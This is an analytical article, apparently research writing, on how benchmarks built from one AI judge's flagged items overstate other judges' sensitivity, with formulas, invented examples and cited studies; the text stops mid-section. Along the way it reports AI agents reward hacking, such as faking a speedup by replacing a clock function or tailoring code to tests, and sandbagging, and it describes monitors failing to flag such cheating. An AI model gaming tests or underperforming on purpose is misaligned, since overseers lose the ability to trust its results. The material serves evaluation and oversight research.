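# Selection bias in benchmarks built from items that one AI judge flagged

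## How AI judges are tested and how a benchmark of flagged items is made

An AI judge is a language model that checks another model's output for failures, such as false statements, broken rules or attempts to cheat on a test. Developers and outside evaluators rely on judges because models produce far more text than people can read. Judges also make mistakes, so researchers test them on outputs whose correct verdict is already known, which must include some known failures. One easy way to find failures is to run a judge over many outputs and have people check only the ones it flags. But those people never see the failures that the judge misses, so the test leaves them out. Statisticians call this selection bias, which means that a sample differs systematically from the population it should represent because of how it was collected.

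### What an AI judge does

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, built a fairly typical judge in 2025 to search its own test logs for cheating. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes the judge. The judge model receives a rubric that lists the known kinds of cheating, with examples of what does and does not count. It also receives the transcript of the tested model's work and background on the task, including the intended solution. For each kind of cheating it finds, it returns a confidence score from 1 to 10, a justification, and the numbers of the messages a human should check. CAISI ran three such models, averaged their scores, and reported a detection when the average was 5 or more.

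Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, use "scanner" for any automated way of finding patterns in logs, including AI judges. Other groups write "monitor" or "autograder". People usually turn the judge's score into a yes or a no, and a yes is a flag even if it is wrong.

Judges can miss failures that seem obvious. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes a run in which an agent was asked to make a piece of code run faster but instead replaced the clock function, so that elapsed time looked a thousand times shorter. The judge, OpenAI's o4-mini, gave the run a cheating score of 0 out of 10 and credited the agent with valid optimisations. Judges also miss subtler errors. For *JuICE* (2026), native speakers from four countries marked culturally or linguistically wrong passages in long AI-written answers, and no judge tested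 found more than 48% of the marked errors. Pinpointing a passage is harder than flagging a whole answer, so that figure does not apply to judges that only flag whole answers, but it is still a good reason to check how much a judge misses.

### What a test of a judge measures

Testing a judge is called meta-evaluation. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, defines it as assessing the quality of the evaluator itself, and notes that researchers often treat human preferences as the gold standard. The test compares the judge's verdicts with reference labels and summarizes the comparison in a few rates.

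| Term | Meaning | What a tester needs in order to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Reference label | The verdict taken as correct, usually from expert human review | People who can recognise the failure |
| Sensitivity (recall) | Share of all failures that the judge flags | All the failures, or a fair sample of them |
| False-alarm rate | Share of sound items that the judge flags | A fair sample of sound items |
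| Precision | Share of the judge's flags that are right | Only the items that the judge flagged |

Lowering the score at which a verdict counts as a flag raises both sensitivity and the false-alarm rate, because the judge then flags more failures and more sound items. A sensitivity reported without its false-alarm rate therefore means little. Some papers combine precision and sensitivity into the F1 score, their harmonic mean, which is 1 for a perfect judge. The best judge in *JuICE* scored 0.51.

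The meanings of "sensitivity" and "specificity" depend on which case counts as positive. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) takes a correct response as the positive case, so its "sensitivity" is the share of correct responses that the judge passes. Its "specificity" is the share of incorrect responses that the judge catches, which would be sensitivity in a paper on failure detection.

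The right-hand column of the table matters most for what follows. People can measure precision by checking only the flagged items, but to measure sensitivity they also need to count the failures the judge did not flag, because the denominator includes all failures.

In *Counsel*, by Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues (2026), three judge configurations commented on individual steps taken by customer-service and coding agents, and human annotators then reviewed the steps that a judge had flagged. The annotators rejected 287 of 1,131 flags outright, which gives a precision of about 75% if a flag in the right place counts as right even when the judge explained it badly. Rejection rates varied widely between judges. Annotators rejected 187 of 453 flags from one model running at low reasoning effort, and 32 of 248 from another model. Pisupati and colleagues state that their data can be used to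 measure precision but not recall.

They can still compare the judges' recall with each other. On the coding tasks, one judge produced 33 fully correct flags and another 19, so the first had 74% greater recall. The total number of failures is unknown, but it cancels out of the ratio. This comparison works only for judges whose flags the annotators reviewed, because any extra failures a new judge found would have no label.

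### How flagged failures become a benchmark

In its simplest form the procedure has five steps.

1. Curators collect outputs of the kind they care about, for instance every transcript that a coding agent produced in a month. This full set is the target population, the thing about which the eventual score should inform them.
2. They run one judge over all of it. This is the curating judge.
3. They send its flags to human reviewers. Outputs without a flag go no further.
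4. The reviewers throw out the false alarms, and the confirmed failures enter the benchmark.
5. The curators add sound items, because otherwise a judge that flagged everything would get a perfect score. They may use the rejected flags, outputs that the judge passed, or outputs that somebody checked separately.

A flagged-only benchmark is a test set whose failures were all flagged by one judge and then confirmed. Another team can run its own judge on the set and report the share of failures it catches as its sensitivity. This figure excludes missed failures, which are those the curating judge did not flag.

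People work like this for two good reasons, and rarity is the first. CAISI searched for cheating on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs that agents have to fix. Across 498 tasks, its judge and human checkers found 5 in which o4-mini had passed by tailoring its code to the tests, and 2 in which another OpenAI model, o3, had looked up a later version of the code. At the higher of those rates, someone reading transcripts at random would get through about 10,000 to collect a hundred cases. (CAISI adds that its judge may have missed some, so the true rate could be higher.)

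The second reason is the time each reading takes. In *Counsel*, review took about 20 minutes per customer-service transcript and 30 per coding transcript, even with the judges' comments marking the suspect steps. Pisupati and colleagues explain that they left out transcripts without flags to spare the annotators from having to do the whole search themselves.

CAISI's official guidance, *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, warns that spot checks may miss infrequent behaviour, and recommends starting with "overzealous" judges whose false alarms people can remove afterwards. It also advises evaluators to store the human labels and re-use them for validation. This is sensible, but it can turn the results of a search for cheating into a test set that nobody deliberately designed. For rare behaviour, Dubois and colleagues likewise suggest running a broad scanner first and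 reviewing by hand what it flags. They also recommend reviewing some unflagged cases, a step that a benchmark built only from flagged items omits.

In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) built a small benchmark of flagged items to find which judge best detects a tested model saying that it suspects a test. They picked the 72 of 352 transcripts that at least one judge setting had scored above the minimum. One author rated 65 of these by hand and skipped the other seven, which were in languages the author could not assess. The team then chose its judges by how well they agreed with these ratings. They state that the benchmark does not represent transcripts that no judge flagged.

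Both this collection and *Counsel* pooled flags from several judges, so a failure was left out only if every judge missed it. A benchmark built from one judge's flags is the limiting case and the easiest to reason about.

Curators can also build the set of failures without using AI judges. *CLExEval* (2026), a test of clinical reasoning, took 142 outputs that human experts had scored low and counted how often four AI judges approved them. *JuICE* used both people and AI judges to find failures. Two native speakers and two AI judges each searched all 1,050 answers, and an error entered the data only if the human validators agreed on it. A failure that both judges missed could still be included if a person found it. This process required 44 annotators and two full human readings of every answer.

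### MALT, a collection with several ways in

METR had been using AI judges to look for behaviour that could spoil its evaluations, but it had no labelled data to check whether they worked. So in 2025 it released MALT (Manually-reviewed Agentic Labeled Transcripts), a dataset of 10,919 transcripts of agents working on software and research problems, from 21 models and 403 tasks. It focuses on reward hacking, where a model gets its score by exploiting the task instead of doing it, and sandbagging, where a model underperforms on purpose.

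METR produced 1,505 of the failed runs by prompting models to misbehave or by editing the transcripts afterwards. It found the natural examples, including 103 runs with reward hacking, by searching existing runs for anomalous scores and for keywords such as "cheating", "exploit" and "hack", and by having models classify some of the transcripts. A person then reviewed every reward-hacking run before METR included it. The runs labeled as sound consist of 1,014 that people had checked and 8,229 that METR presumed benign, with an expected label error of about 6%.

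MALT is a selective collection, but it isn't limited to flagged items. A hack that the automated classification missed could still be included because of an unusual score or a keyword. These extra routes proved useful in METR's evaluation of GPT-5, where the judges failed to flag a few obvious hacks that METR found by other means. A hack was unlikely to get into MALT if it had an ordinary score and none of the keywords, and the classifier missed it.

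METR warns against reading the label frequencies as base rates, because some tasks are more likely than others to produce anomalous scores and because of how it chose runs for review. The 103 reward-hacking runs make up about 1% of the dataset, but that percentage doesn't measure how often models hack. With the false-alarm rate held at 5%, METR's best judges caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging in the reviewed data. Selection can distort these sensitivities too, if the failures that a search finds are easier to detect than those it misses.

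### An invented example

Suppose a company has 10,000 transcripts from a customer-service agent, and the agent breaks company policy in 1,000 of them. These numbers are made up. Of the failures, 500 are obvious, such as a refund the policy plainly forbids. Another 300 are moderate. The last 200 are subtle, and a reader can spot them only by comparing messages far apart in the conversation.

The company uses judge A to build a benchmark. It will later want to test two other judges, B and C. If somebody ran all three over the full set, they would flag these failures:

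| Failures | Number | Judge A (curating) | Evaluator B | Evaluator C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 500 | 475 (95%) | 450 (90%) | 350 (70%) |
| Moderate | 300 | 150 (50%) | 120 (40%) | 180 (60%) |
| Subtle | 200 | 20 (10%) | 40 (20%) | 120 (60%) |
| All | 1,000 | 645 (64.5%) | 610 (61%) | 650 (65%) |

Like A, B is good at detecting obvious failures and poor at detecting subtle ones. C misses more of the obvious failures than B does, but its sensitivity drops much less as failures get harder to see. Over the whole population, C's sensitivity is four percentage points higher than B's.

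Judge A also flags 255 of the 9,000 transcripts without failures, a false-alarm rate of 2.8%. The human reviewers get 900 flagged transcripts, of which 645 contain failures, so the judge's precision is about 72%. At 20 minutes per transcript, the review takes 300 hours, compared with more than 3,300 hours to review every transcript. If the reviewers make no mistakes, they confirm the 645 failures and reject the 255 false alarms, but the other 355 failures remain unidentified among the unflagged transcripts.

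The company sees much less than the table shows. It knows that there were 900 flags and 645 confirmed failures, but not that there are 1,000 failures in all or how many of them are subtle. It can compare B with C only on the 645 failures that A found.

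## Why failures flagged by one judge overstate another judge's sensitivity

Suppose the company runs judges B and C on the 645 failures that judge A flagged and the reviewers confirmed, and that B and C catch each kind of failure at the same rate as in the full set. The counts below are averages, so some end in a half.

| Failures | Target population | Benchmark | B flags | C flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
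| Obvious | 500 (50%) | 475 (73.6%) | 427.5 | 332.5 |
| Moderate | 300 (30%) | 150 (23.3%) | 60 | 90 |
| Subtle | 200 (20%) | 20 (3.1%) | 4 | 12 |
| All | 1,000 | 645 | 491.5 (76.2%) | 434.5 (67.4%) |

B scores 76.2% against a true sensitivity of 61%, and C scores 67.4% against a true sensitivity of 65%. The benchmark overstates B's sensitivity by 15 points and C's by only 2, so it ranks B above C even though C is more sensitive.

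The benchmark overstates B's sensitivity because its mix of failures differs from the population's, even though all 645 labels are correct. Judge A catches nearly all the obvious failures and few of the subtle ones, so obvious failures make up 73.6% of the benchmark but 50% of the population, while subtle ones make up 3.1% of the benchmark but 20% of the population. B does badly on subtle failures, but the benchmark contains only 20 of them, so they barely lower its measured sensitivity.

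A missed 25 obvious, 150 moderate and 180 subtle failures, 355 in total. B would catch 33.4% of them and C about 61%. If the company wants a second judge to run alongside A, it should care about these failures. C finds nearly twice as many of them as B, but the benchmark would lead the company to choose B.

A bigger benchmark would not fix this. With 645 failures, the 95% confidence interval around B's score runs from about 73% to 79.5%, well above the true value of 61%. Having A search ten times as many transcripts would narrow the interval, but it would still be centred on 76.2%.

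### The covariance formula

The same calculation works for any two judges. The curating judge flags a given failure with probability *a*, and the evaluator flags it with probability *b*. Both probabilities vary from one failure to the next. The evaluator's true sensitivity is E[*b*] and the curating judge's is E[*a*], where E[ ] is the average over all failures in the target population.

E[*a*] is also the share of failures that get into the benchmark, as long as the reviewers confirm every correct flag. If the two judges err independently once the failure is fixed, the chance that both flag it is *a* times *b*, and E[*ab*] is the share of all failures that both judges flag. The benchmark score is the second share divided by the first:

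benchmark sensitivity = E[*ab*] / E[*a*]

The covariance of *a* and *b*, written Cov(*a*, *b*), is defined as E[*ab*] − E[*a*]E[*b*]. It is positive if the failures that one judge finds easy tend to be easy for the other as well. Replacing E[*ab*] with E[*a*]E[*b*] + Cov(*a*, *b*) gives

benchmark sensitivity = E[*b*] + Cov(*a*, *b*) / E[*a*]

The first term is the number the tester wants, and the second is the bias. In the example the terms have these values:

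| Term | In words | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| E[*a*] | Share of failures that A flags | 0.645 | 0.645 |
| E[*b*] | Evaluator's true sensitivity | 0.610 | 0.650 |
| E[*ab*] | Share of failures that both flag | 0.4915 | 0.4345 |
| Cov(*a*, *b*) | How far the two judges' chances rise and fall together | 0.098 | 0.015 |
| Cov(*a*, *b*) / E[*a*] | Bias | 0.152 | 0.024 |

The bias also equals the share of failures the curating judge missed, multiplied by the gap between the evaluator's sensitivity on flagged failures and on missed ones. For B that is 0.355 × 42.8 points, or 15.2 points again, though the company doesn't know either the share or the gap.

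The bias varies with how closely an evaluator's strengths and weaknesses match those of the curating judge, so the benchmark can rank evaluators in the wrong order. B's true sensitivity is 4 points below C's, but its bias is 12.8 points larger, so B scores 8.8 points higher on the benchmark. The company cannot use the ratio of recalls instead, as Pisupati and colleagues did with *Counsel*, because its reviewers have seen only A's flags.

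None of this mathematics is new. Statisticians would call the benchmark a weighted sample, with each failure weighted by its chance *a* of being recorded, and Rao (1984) traces the study of such samples to R. A. Fisher in 1934. The covariance also appears in software engineering. In 1985 Eckhardt and Lee showed that programs written by independent teams tend to fail on the same inputs, because some inputs are hard for everyone. *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) applies the idea to two methods of finding faults in a single program, which is very similar to having two judges read the same transcripts.

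Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, uses the formula for pairs of AI systems, one writing code and the other checking it, and explains why the covariance is usually positive. Suppose that failures can be put in order of difficulty, and that neither judge gets better as they get harder. Take any two failures. Whichever is easier for A is then at least as easy for B, so the difference in *a* and the difference in *b* never have opposite signs, and their product is never negative. The average of that product over random pairs is twice the covariance, so the covariance cannot be negative either. (Ghanem works with the chances of making and missing an error rather than of flagging one. For two judges this makes no difference, since chances of missing have the same covariance as chances of flagging.)

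C fits this description too, but its detection rates are nearly flat, so the covariance is small.

### Independence given the item

The formula takes the chance of a joint flag to be *ab*, which is correct only if, for a particular transcript, A's flag on this run doesn't change the chance that B will flag it. Two judges can meet this condition and still agree most of the time, because both catch the easy transcripts and miss the hard ones. Littlewood and colleagues call this condition conditional independence, and warn that people often mistakenly infer from it the much stronger claim that the two methods fail independently overall.

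The condition is plausible for separate runs of separate models, because once the transcript and prompts are fixed, only the randomness in each model's own output remains. The condition fails if the evaluator can read the curating judge's justification or the message numbers that the judge picked out for human reviewers. Ghanem makes the same point about a person who reads the machine's verdict before forming a view.

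The formula works without this assumption if Cov(*a*, *b*) is replaced with the covariance of the verdicts themselves, scored as 1 for a flag and 0 for no flag. If the evaluator tends to copy the curating judge, this covariance is larger than Cov(*a*, *b*), which makes the bias larger too.

Medicine has a related problem called verification bias. In *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, Storey, Huang and colleagues (2015) assumed that blood culture, the usual reference test, finds half of all typhoid cases and never gives a false positive, and that a new test finds 80% of cases. If the two tests' results are independent among infected patients, the new test also finds 80% of the patients whose blood culture is positive. If their correlation is 0.4, the covariance is 0.08, and the new test finds 0.80 + 0.08/0.50, or 96%, of those patients.

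The company's example needs a stronger assumption than the formula does, because it treats all failures of one kind as equally hard to detect. Real failures of one kind would differ. For example, two transcripts might both count as moderate even though the agent misquotes a price in one and skips an identity check in the other. If A and B both tend to overlook skipped checks, the failures they catch will overlap more than the table suggests.

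The class rates alone allow a wide range of benchmark scores. If B's flags overlapped with A's as much as the rates allow within each kind of failure, B would score 91.5%. With as little overlap as possible, it would score 65.9%, which is still above its true sensitivity. For C, the range is 55.0% to 80.6%. The reversed ranking therefore depends on the extra assumption as well as the class rates, and anyone comparing real judges would have to measure the overlap. There is some reason to expect overlap, since Ghanem cites a study in which language models' errors became more correlated as the models became more capable.

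### When the bias is zero or negative

The bias disappears when the covariance is zero. This happens if the curating judge is equally likely to catch every failure, because its flags are then a random sample of the failures. A curating judge that misses nothing is a special case, with *a* equal to 1 for every failure. The covariance is also zero if the evaluator is equally likely to catch every failure. For example, an evaluator that catches 61% of each kind of failure would score 61% whatever mix the benchmark contained. Finally, the covariance is zero if both judges' chances of catching a failure vary across failures but are uncorrelated.

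If the covariance is negative, the benchmark understates the evaluator's sensitivity. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis*, a study of COVID-19 testing, states that when two tests are positively dependent, the second is more sensitive among people who tested positive on the first and less sensitive among those who tested negative. Negative dependence has the opposite effect.

The benchmark underestimates a judge's sensitivity if that judge is better at catching the kinds of failure the curating judge tends to miss. Suppose the company has a fourth judge, D, designed to compare messages far apart in a conversation, that often misses plain violations. D catches 50% of the obvious failures, 70% of the moderate ones and 90% of the subtle ones. Its true sensitivity is 64%, but it scores 55.9% on A's benchmark, about 20 points below B, even though it would be the best of the three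 at finding what A missed.

A similar pattern appeared in an experiment that Littlewood and colleagues used to illustrate their model. Computer science students looked for faults in two simulated railway-signalling programs, each with eight planted faults. One group of 27 read the code, and another group of 36 tested the program by running it. In the second program, the two groups had trouble with different faults. For example, 15% of the readers and 94% of the testers missed one fault, while 81% of the readers and 28% of the testers missed another.

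The covariance there was −0.038. With a code reader as the curating judge and a tester as the evaluator, the benchmark would contain only faults that a reader had found. Testers would score about 43.9% on it, though they found 50.7% of all the faults on average. In the first program the covariance was slightly positive, at 0.004, and the same calculation raises the testers' score from 52.8% to 53.5%.

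Eight faults per program are too few to show which sign is normal. The two groups also used different methods, one reading the program and the other running it. Littlewood and Miller had already shown in 1989, in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, that development teams with different methods produce programs that fail together less often. Two AI judges usually read the same transcript with similar prompts, so although a negative bias is possible, a tester should have some evidence before assuming it.

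### The curating judge's score on its own benchmark

Judge A may also appear in the results. If the company reuses A's original verdicts, A scores 100%, because a failure is in the set only if A flagged it. Any other judge would also score 100% on a benchmark built from its own flags.

Running A again on the failures it flagged also overstates its sensitivity, even though a language model can give different verdicts on the same input. The formula covers this case with A in both roles. The covariance of *a* with itself is its variance, so the score is E[*a*] + Var(*a*)/E[*a*]. In the example, the new run catches 95% of the 475 obvious failures, half of the 150 moderate ones and 10% of the 20 subtle ones. A therefore scores about 528 out of 645, or 82%, against a true sensitivity of 64.5%. It would score well above C, although C is slightly more sensitive.

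A variance cannot be negative, so on average the judge scores at least its true sensitivity on a fresh run. The two are equal only if the judge is equally likely to flag every failure. Littlewood and colleagues prove the equivalent result for applying one fault-finding method twice. The second pass finds less than independence would predict, because whatever the first pass missed is probably hard for that method to find.

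The figure of 82% assumes that every failure's chance equals the rate for its class, for example that A has an even chance of flagging each moderate failure every time it runs. Two runs of A would then disagree on about 23% of all failures. Real judges are a good deal steadier than that:

- Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, had four judges choose the better of two answers, ten times over, at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness from a model's output. The share of verdicts that flipped ranged from 0.13% to 9.7%, depending on the judge. For the main judge the flips came from a minority of wavering items, on which the verdict flipped about 40% of the time.
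- Researchers at Meta tested nine judges for *Jagged Judges* (2026) on tasks that included spotting unsafe and toxic text. They repeated the question, added a meaningless string to the prompt, or swapped the order of two arguments. Averaged over these tests, each judge changed between 2% and 9% of its verdicts, even though the researchers had picked items on which judges were likely to be unsure.
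- In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), single runs of a dozen judges matched the judge's own majority verdict on about 92% to 99.5% of items.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found the same split between steady and wavering items at temperature 1, a more random setting. Across 29 tasks, many verdicts never flipped, while a few were close to a coin toss. If A behaves like this, it nearly always flags about half of its 300 moderate failures and nearly always misses the rest, rather than having an even chance of flagging each one.

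The second run's score therefore rises. If two runs disagree on a share *d* of all failures, the expected score is 1 − *d*/(2E[*a*]). A's sensitivity, E[*a*], is 64.5%, so disagreement on 9% of failures gives a score of 93%, and disagreement on 2% gives 98%. These figures are rough because the published rates cover all items, not only failures. But they suggest that a judge's score on its own benchmark mostly measures how repeatable its verdicts are, since a judge that missed the same third of all failures every time would score 100%.

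The railway experiment shows the same effect of averaging within classes. Littlewood and colleagues calculated their results twice, once from the miss rate of each fault and once from the average miss rates of two classes of fault. The code readers found 57.4% of the faults in the two programs combined. Of the faults that one reader had already found, a second reader would find 61.8% by the class averages and 68.3% by the individual rates. The covariance between readers and testers hardly changed, from −0.018 to −0.017. In that data at least, class averages were good enough for comparing two different methods but understated how much the faults found by two uses of the same method would overlap.

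### Stricter thresholds and weaker curating judges

If the curators require a higher score for a flag, fewer failures enter the benchmark. The judge probably gives subtle failures lower scores than obvious ones, so the subtle ones are excluded first. The rates below are invented, except for the second row, which repeats the earlier rates for judge A.

| Threshold for the curating judge | Obvious, moderate and subtle failures flagged | Benchmark size | B's score | C's score |
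|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter | 80%, 20%, 1% | 462 | 83.2% | 68.7% |
| As in the example | 95%, 50%, 10% | 645 | 76.2% | 67.4% |
| More lenient | 99%, 80%, 40% | 815 | 68.4% | 66.1% |
| Very lenient | 100%, 90%, 70% | 910 | 64.4% | 65.5% |
| Flags every failure | 100%, 100%, 100% | 1,000 | 61.0% | 65.0% |

At the strict setting, the whole benchmark contains two subtle failures, and B's lead over C grows to more than 14 points. The ranking is correct only at the very lenient setting, where the curating judge catches 91% of all failures. Starting with an overzealous judge, as CAISI advises, therefore makes the collected cases more representative as well as catching more cheating.

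A weaker curating judge does not necessarily cause a larger bias. Suppose the company's reviewers have time for only half of A's flags and choose them at random. The benchmark loses half its failures, but the mix stays the same, so B still scores 76.2% on average. The same is true if the curating judge is half as likely as A to catch each kind of failure. The bias is the covariance divided by E[*a*], and halving every value of *a* halves both, so the bias does not change.

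Some judges in real use are very weak. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), the judge that checked a food-ordering agent caught about a fifth of the defects that human reviewers found. The researchers had sought out difficult conversations, so its rate on ordinary traffic may differ. If a judge caught 20% of each kind of failure in the company's transcripts, its flags would make a small but unbiased benchmark. If it caught 40% of the obvious failures and nothing else, its overall sensitivity would also be 20%, but the benchmark would consist entirely of obvious failures, and B would score 90% on it.

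The curating judge's sensitivity determines the largest possible bias, which is the share of failures that judge missed. This maximum is 35.5 percentage points for A and 80 for a judge that catches one failure in five.

The same problem can arise when people choose the items. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* points out that if human staff notice only obvious cases, catching everything they flagged is weak evidence that a monitor is sensitive.

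Human reviewers can also add to the bias by failing to confirm real failures that the judge flagged. The example assumes that they confirm all of A's correct flags, but even careful reviewers miss things. When two annotators for *Catching One in Five* disagreed, 7 of the 8 disagreements were real defects that one had caught and the other had missed. To account for such misses, *a* in the formula has to be the chance that the judge flags a failure and a reviewer confirms it. If the company's reviewers confirmed all of A's correct flags on obvious failures, 90% on moderate ones and 60% on subtle ones, the benchmark would shrink to 622 failures and B's score would rise from 76.2% to 77.8%. The change is small because A had already missed 180 of the 200 subtle failures before human review.

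## How far AI judges miss the same failures

The size of the bias depends on how strongly two judges' detections are correlated. The invented rates for judges A, B and C assumed a correlation, but several research groups have measured how often real models err on the same items. Most of them counted false alarms and missed failures together, so their results are only indirect evidence about missed failures.

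### Nine judges, about two independent votes

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families the same 1,000 test items. Each item is a pair of sentences, and the model has to decide whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had already answered each item, and Kohli took their most common answer as correct.

Kohli then scored each judge 1 for every item it got wrong and 0 for every item it got right, and calculated the correlation, φ, between each pair of judges' scores. φ is the covariance of the two judges' errors divided by the product of their standard deviations. It is 0 for unrelated errors and 1 for identical ones. φ averaged 0.39 across the 36 pairs and ranged from 0.16 to 0.60.

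A formula from survey sampling turns this into an effective number of judges. The average of *k* votes, each with variance σ² and all correlated at φ, has a variance of (σ²/*k*)(1 + (*k* − 1)φ). The average of *n* independent votes has a variance of σ²/*n*. Setting the two equal gives

*n* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

For nine judges and a φ of 0.391, *n* is 9/4.13, or 2.18. Adding judges would barely raise *n*, because at that correlation it cannot exceed 1/φ, or about 2.6. Kohli used the same formula to estimate that ten human annotators gave the equivalent of about 5.8 independent votes on these items.

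All nine judges were wrong on 51 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. Some of these items are arguable, since on 22 of them fewer than half of the human annotators chose the answer that counted as correct.

The effective number describes how well votes average out, which matters for a panel of judges but not for a flagged-only benchmark. The correlation is more useful here. If φ is the correlation between two judges' misses, the covariance formula becomes

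bias = φ × √((1 − E[*a*]) / E[*a*]) × √(E[*b*](1 − E[*b*]))

where E[*a*] and E[*b*] are still the sensitivities of the curating judge and the evaluator. With A's sensitivity at 64.5% and B's at 61%, Kohli's correlations would have these effects:

| Correlation between A's and B's misses | B's benchmark score | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 61.0% | 0 points |
| 0.16 (Kohli's least correlated pair) | 66.8% | 5.8 points |
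| 0.39 (Kohli's average) | 75.1% | 14.1 points |
| 0.60 (Kohli's most correlated pair) | 82.8% | 21.8 points |

In the invented example, φ is 0.42 for A and B, which is fairly ordinary, but only 0.07 for A and C, lower than for any pair Kohli tested. But the ranking would still be wrong if C were less unusual. The benchmark ranks B ahead of C whenever B's correlation with A is about 0.11 higher than C's, which is one standard deviation across Kohli's pairs.

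These conversions are only a rough guide, because Kohli's data include errors in every direction and sentence pairs are very different from agent transcripts. The average correlation was 0.44 on a different task, choosing the better of two AI answers.

How hard the items are for people explains little of the correlation between the judges' errors. Kohli grouped the items by how much the human annotators disagreed and shuffled each judge's errors within each group, and the average correlation fell to 0.06. The bias is the same whatever the cause, but this result makes it harder to fix, because balancing a benchmark by how hard people find the items would probably leave most of the correlation in place.

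### Different companies, similar errors

Testing a judge from a different company than the curating judge is probably only a weak precaution, based on Kohli's data. Pairs of judges from the same family had correlations of about 0.44, against an average of 0.39 for pairs from different families, and the three most correlated pairs were all made up of judges from different companies.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 349 models to about 12,000 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard, and of 71 models to about 14,000 questions from another, Helm. For each pair of models, they counted how often both picked the same wrong answer on the questions that both got wrong. The models matched 42% of the time on the first set, compared with 13% for random picks, and 60% of the time on Helm, compared with 33% for random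 picks.

Kim and colleagues used regression to see which features of a pair of models predicted more matching. On the first leaderboard, a shared company added 6.6 percentage points and a shared base architecture added 7.6. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average matched about 5 points more often. On Helm, the same difference in accuracy added 13.5 points, while a shared company added only 2.2. If that pattern holds for judges, replacing two mediocre judges with two excellent ones from rival companies would reduce the number of misses but make the remaining ones more alike.

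This measure doesn't carry over directly to judges that answer yes or no, because two such judges that are both wrong always agree. But Kim and colleagues also used single models as judges, and each judge marked other models' answers right or wrong by comparing them with its own. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it passed any wrong answer that it would have given too. So two judges that would make the same mistake will both tend to miss it in another model's answers.

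Judges with different designs can also make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. It compared one called Jev with three ordinary language-model judges, from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, that reason before answering. All the judges rated the same items, such as learner essays and chatbot replies, against the same criteria.

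Rao and Callison-Burch took the 12 errors about which Jev was most confident from each of seven sets of items rated on a scale. The three language models gave 252 verdicts on these 84 items, and 242 of them (96%) repeated Jev's wrong answer. Rao and Callison-Burch estimated that independent judges would have done so 50.3% of the time, based on how often each judge gave that same wrong answer on other items with the same criterion and the same human rating. For a second decision model, Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. More expensive models from the same three companies repeated Jev's errors about as often.

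It is risky to leave an item unread because the curating judge confidently marked it "no failure". If the verdict is wrong, other judges will probably make the same mistake, and the benchmark won't reveal it because the item was left out.

However, unreliable reference labels make judges look more alike than they are. On the six sets with several human raters, the raters had disagreed among themselves about 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors, so the judges may have had a reasonable case on some of those items. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had three judges from different companies pick the better answer in 2,351 pairs of chatbot answers. All three disagreed with the human vote on 15.8% of the pairs, compared with the 3.5% expected if their disagreements were independent. But each vote came from a single user, and if that user preferred the worse answer, every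 competent judge would disagree with the vote. When Han and Kim combined the votes to decide which of two chatbots was better, the three judges shared only one wrong conclusion in 23 comparisons. Kohli's labels are much less vulnerable to this problem because each is based on the judgments of a hundred people.

### Missed failures on their own

Two studies come closer to what a flagged-only benchmark needs, because they separate missed failures from false alarms.

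In *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), language models wrote feedback on 366 faulty programs by school students, and 14 models judged whether each piece was valid. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models that wrote it and found about 7.5% of it invalid. The judges typically accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected the largest share of invalid feedback, 53.5%, but also accepted the smallest share of valid feedback. A benchmark built from a typical judge's flags would therefore omit more than three quarters of the invalid feedback.

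The judges also tended to reject the same items. A majority vote, which rejected feedback unless at least eight of the 14 judges accepted it, caught 19.2% of the invalid items. If each judge had rejected a random 25% of the invalid items, the vote would have caught only about 4%. Missing verdicts counted against the feedback, which accounts for a little of the difference. Some invalid items drew objections from many judges, but about 69% drew objections from three or fewer.

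Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, measured how much different reviewers' findings overlap. Several models listed the problems in 30 items (code, tutorials and presentation scripts), each with five planted errors. The main comparison was between Claude Opus 4.6, which had written the material and reviewed it in a fresh session, and GPT-5.4. When Claude did both reviews, 52% of the errors that either review found appeared in both. The overlap was 41% when Claude and GPT-5.4 did one review each. Two Claude reviews together found 42.7% of the planted errors, and one review from each model found 56.7%.

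These figures allow a rough estimate of how much such a benchmark would inflate scores. If two Claude reviews together find 42.7% of the errors, and 52% of those appear in both, then each review finds about 33% of all the errors and about 69% of those the other found. By the same reasoning, GPT-5.4 finds about 48% of all the errors but 72% of those a Claude review found. A benchmark built from one Claude review would then overstate GPT-5.4's sensitivity by about 24 percentage points and Claude's by about 36.

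This estimate is rough because it treats averages as if they described a single pair of reviews. Song also matched findings to planted errors by location and keywords, which is imprecise, and kept no raw output from the Claude reviews. Still, it is clear enough that a benchmark built from the errors one model caught would have overstated the other's performance, even though the two models had different strengths.

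### Shared instructions and shared inputs

Judges can also miss the same failures because the people running them gave them the same instructions, or withheld the same material.

In *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors*, Gun (2026) studied four models that searched 15,600 annual reports of US companies (10-K filings) for debt covenants with a numerical threshold. Covenants are loan conditions, such as keeping debt below four times earnings. All four models received the same selected passages and prompt, and the same automatic rules checked what they extracted.

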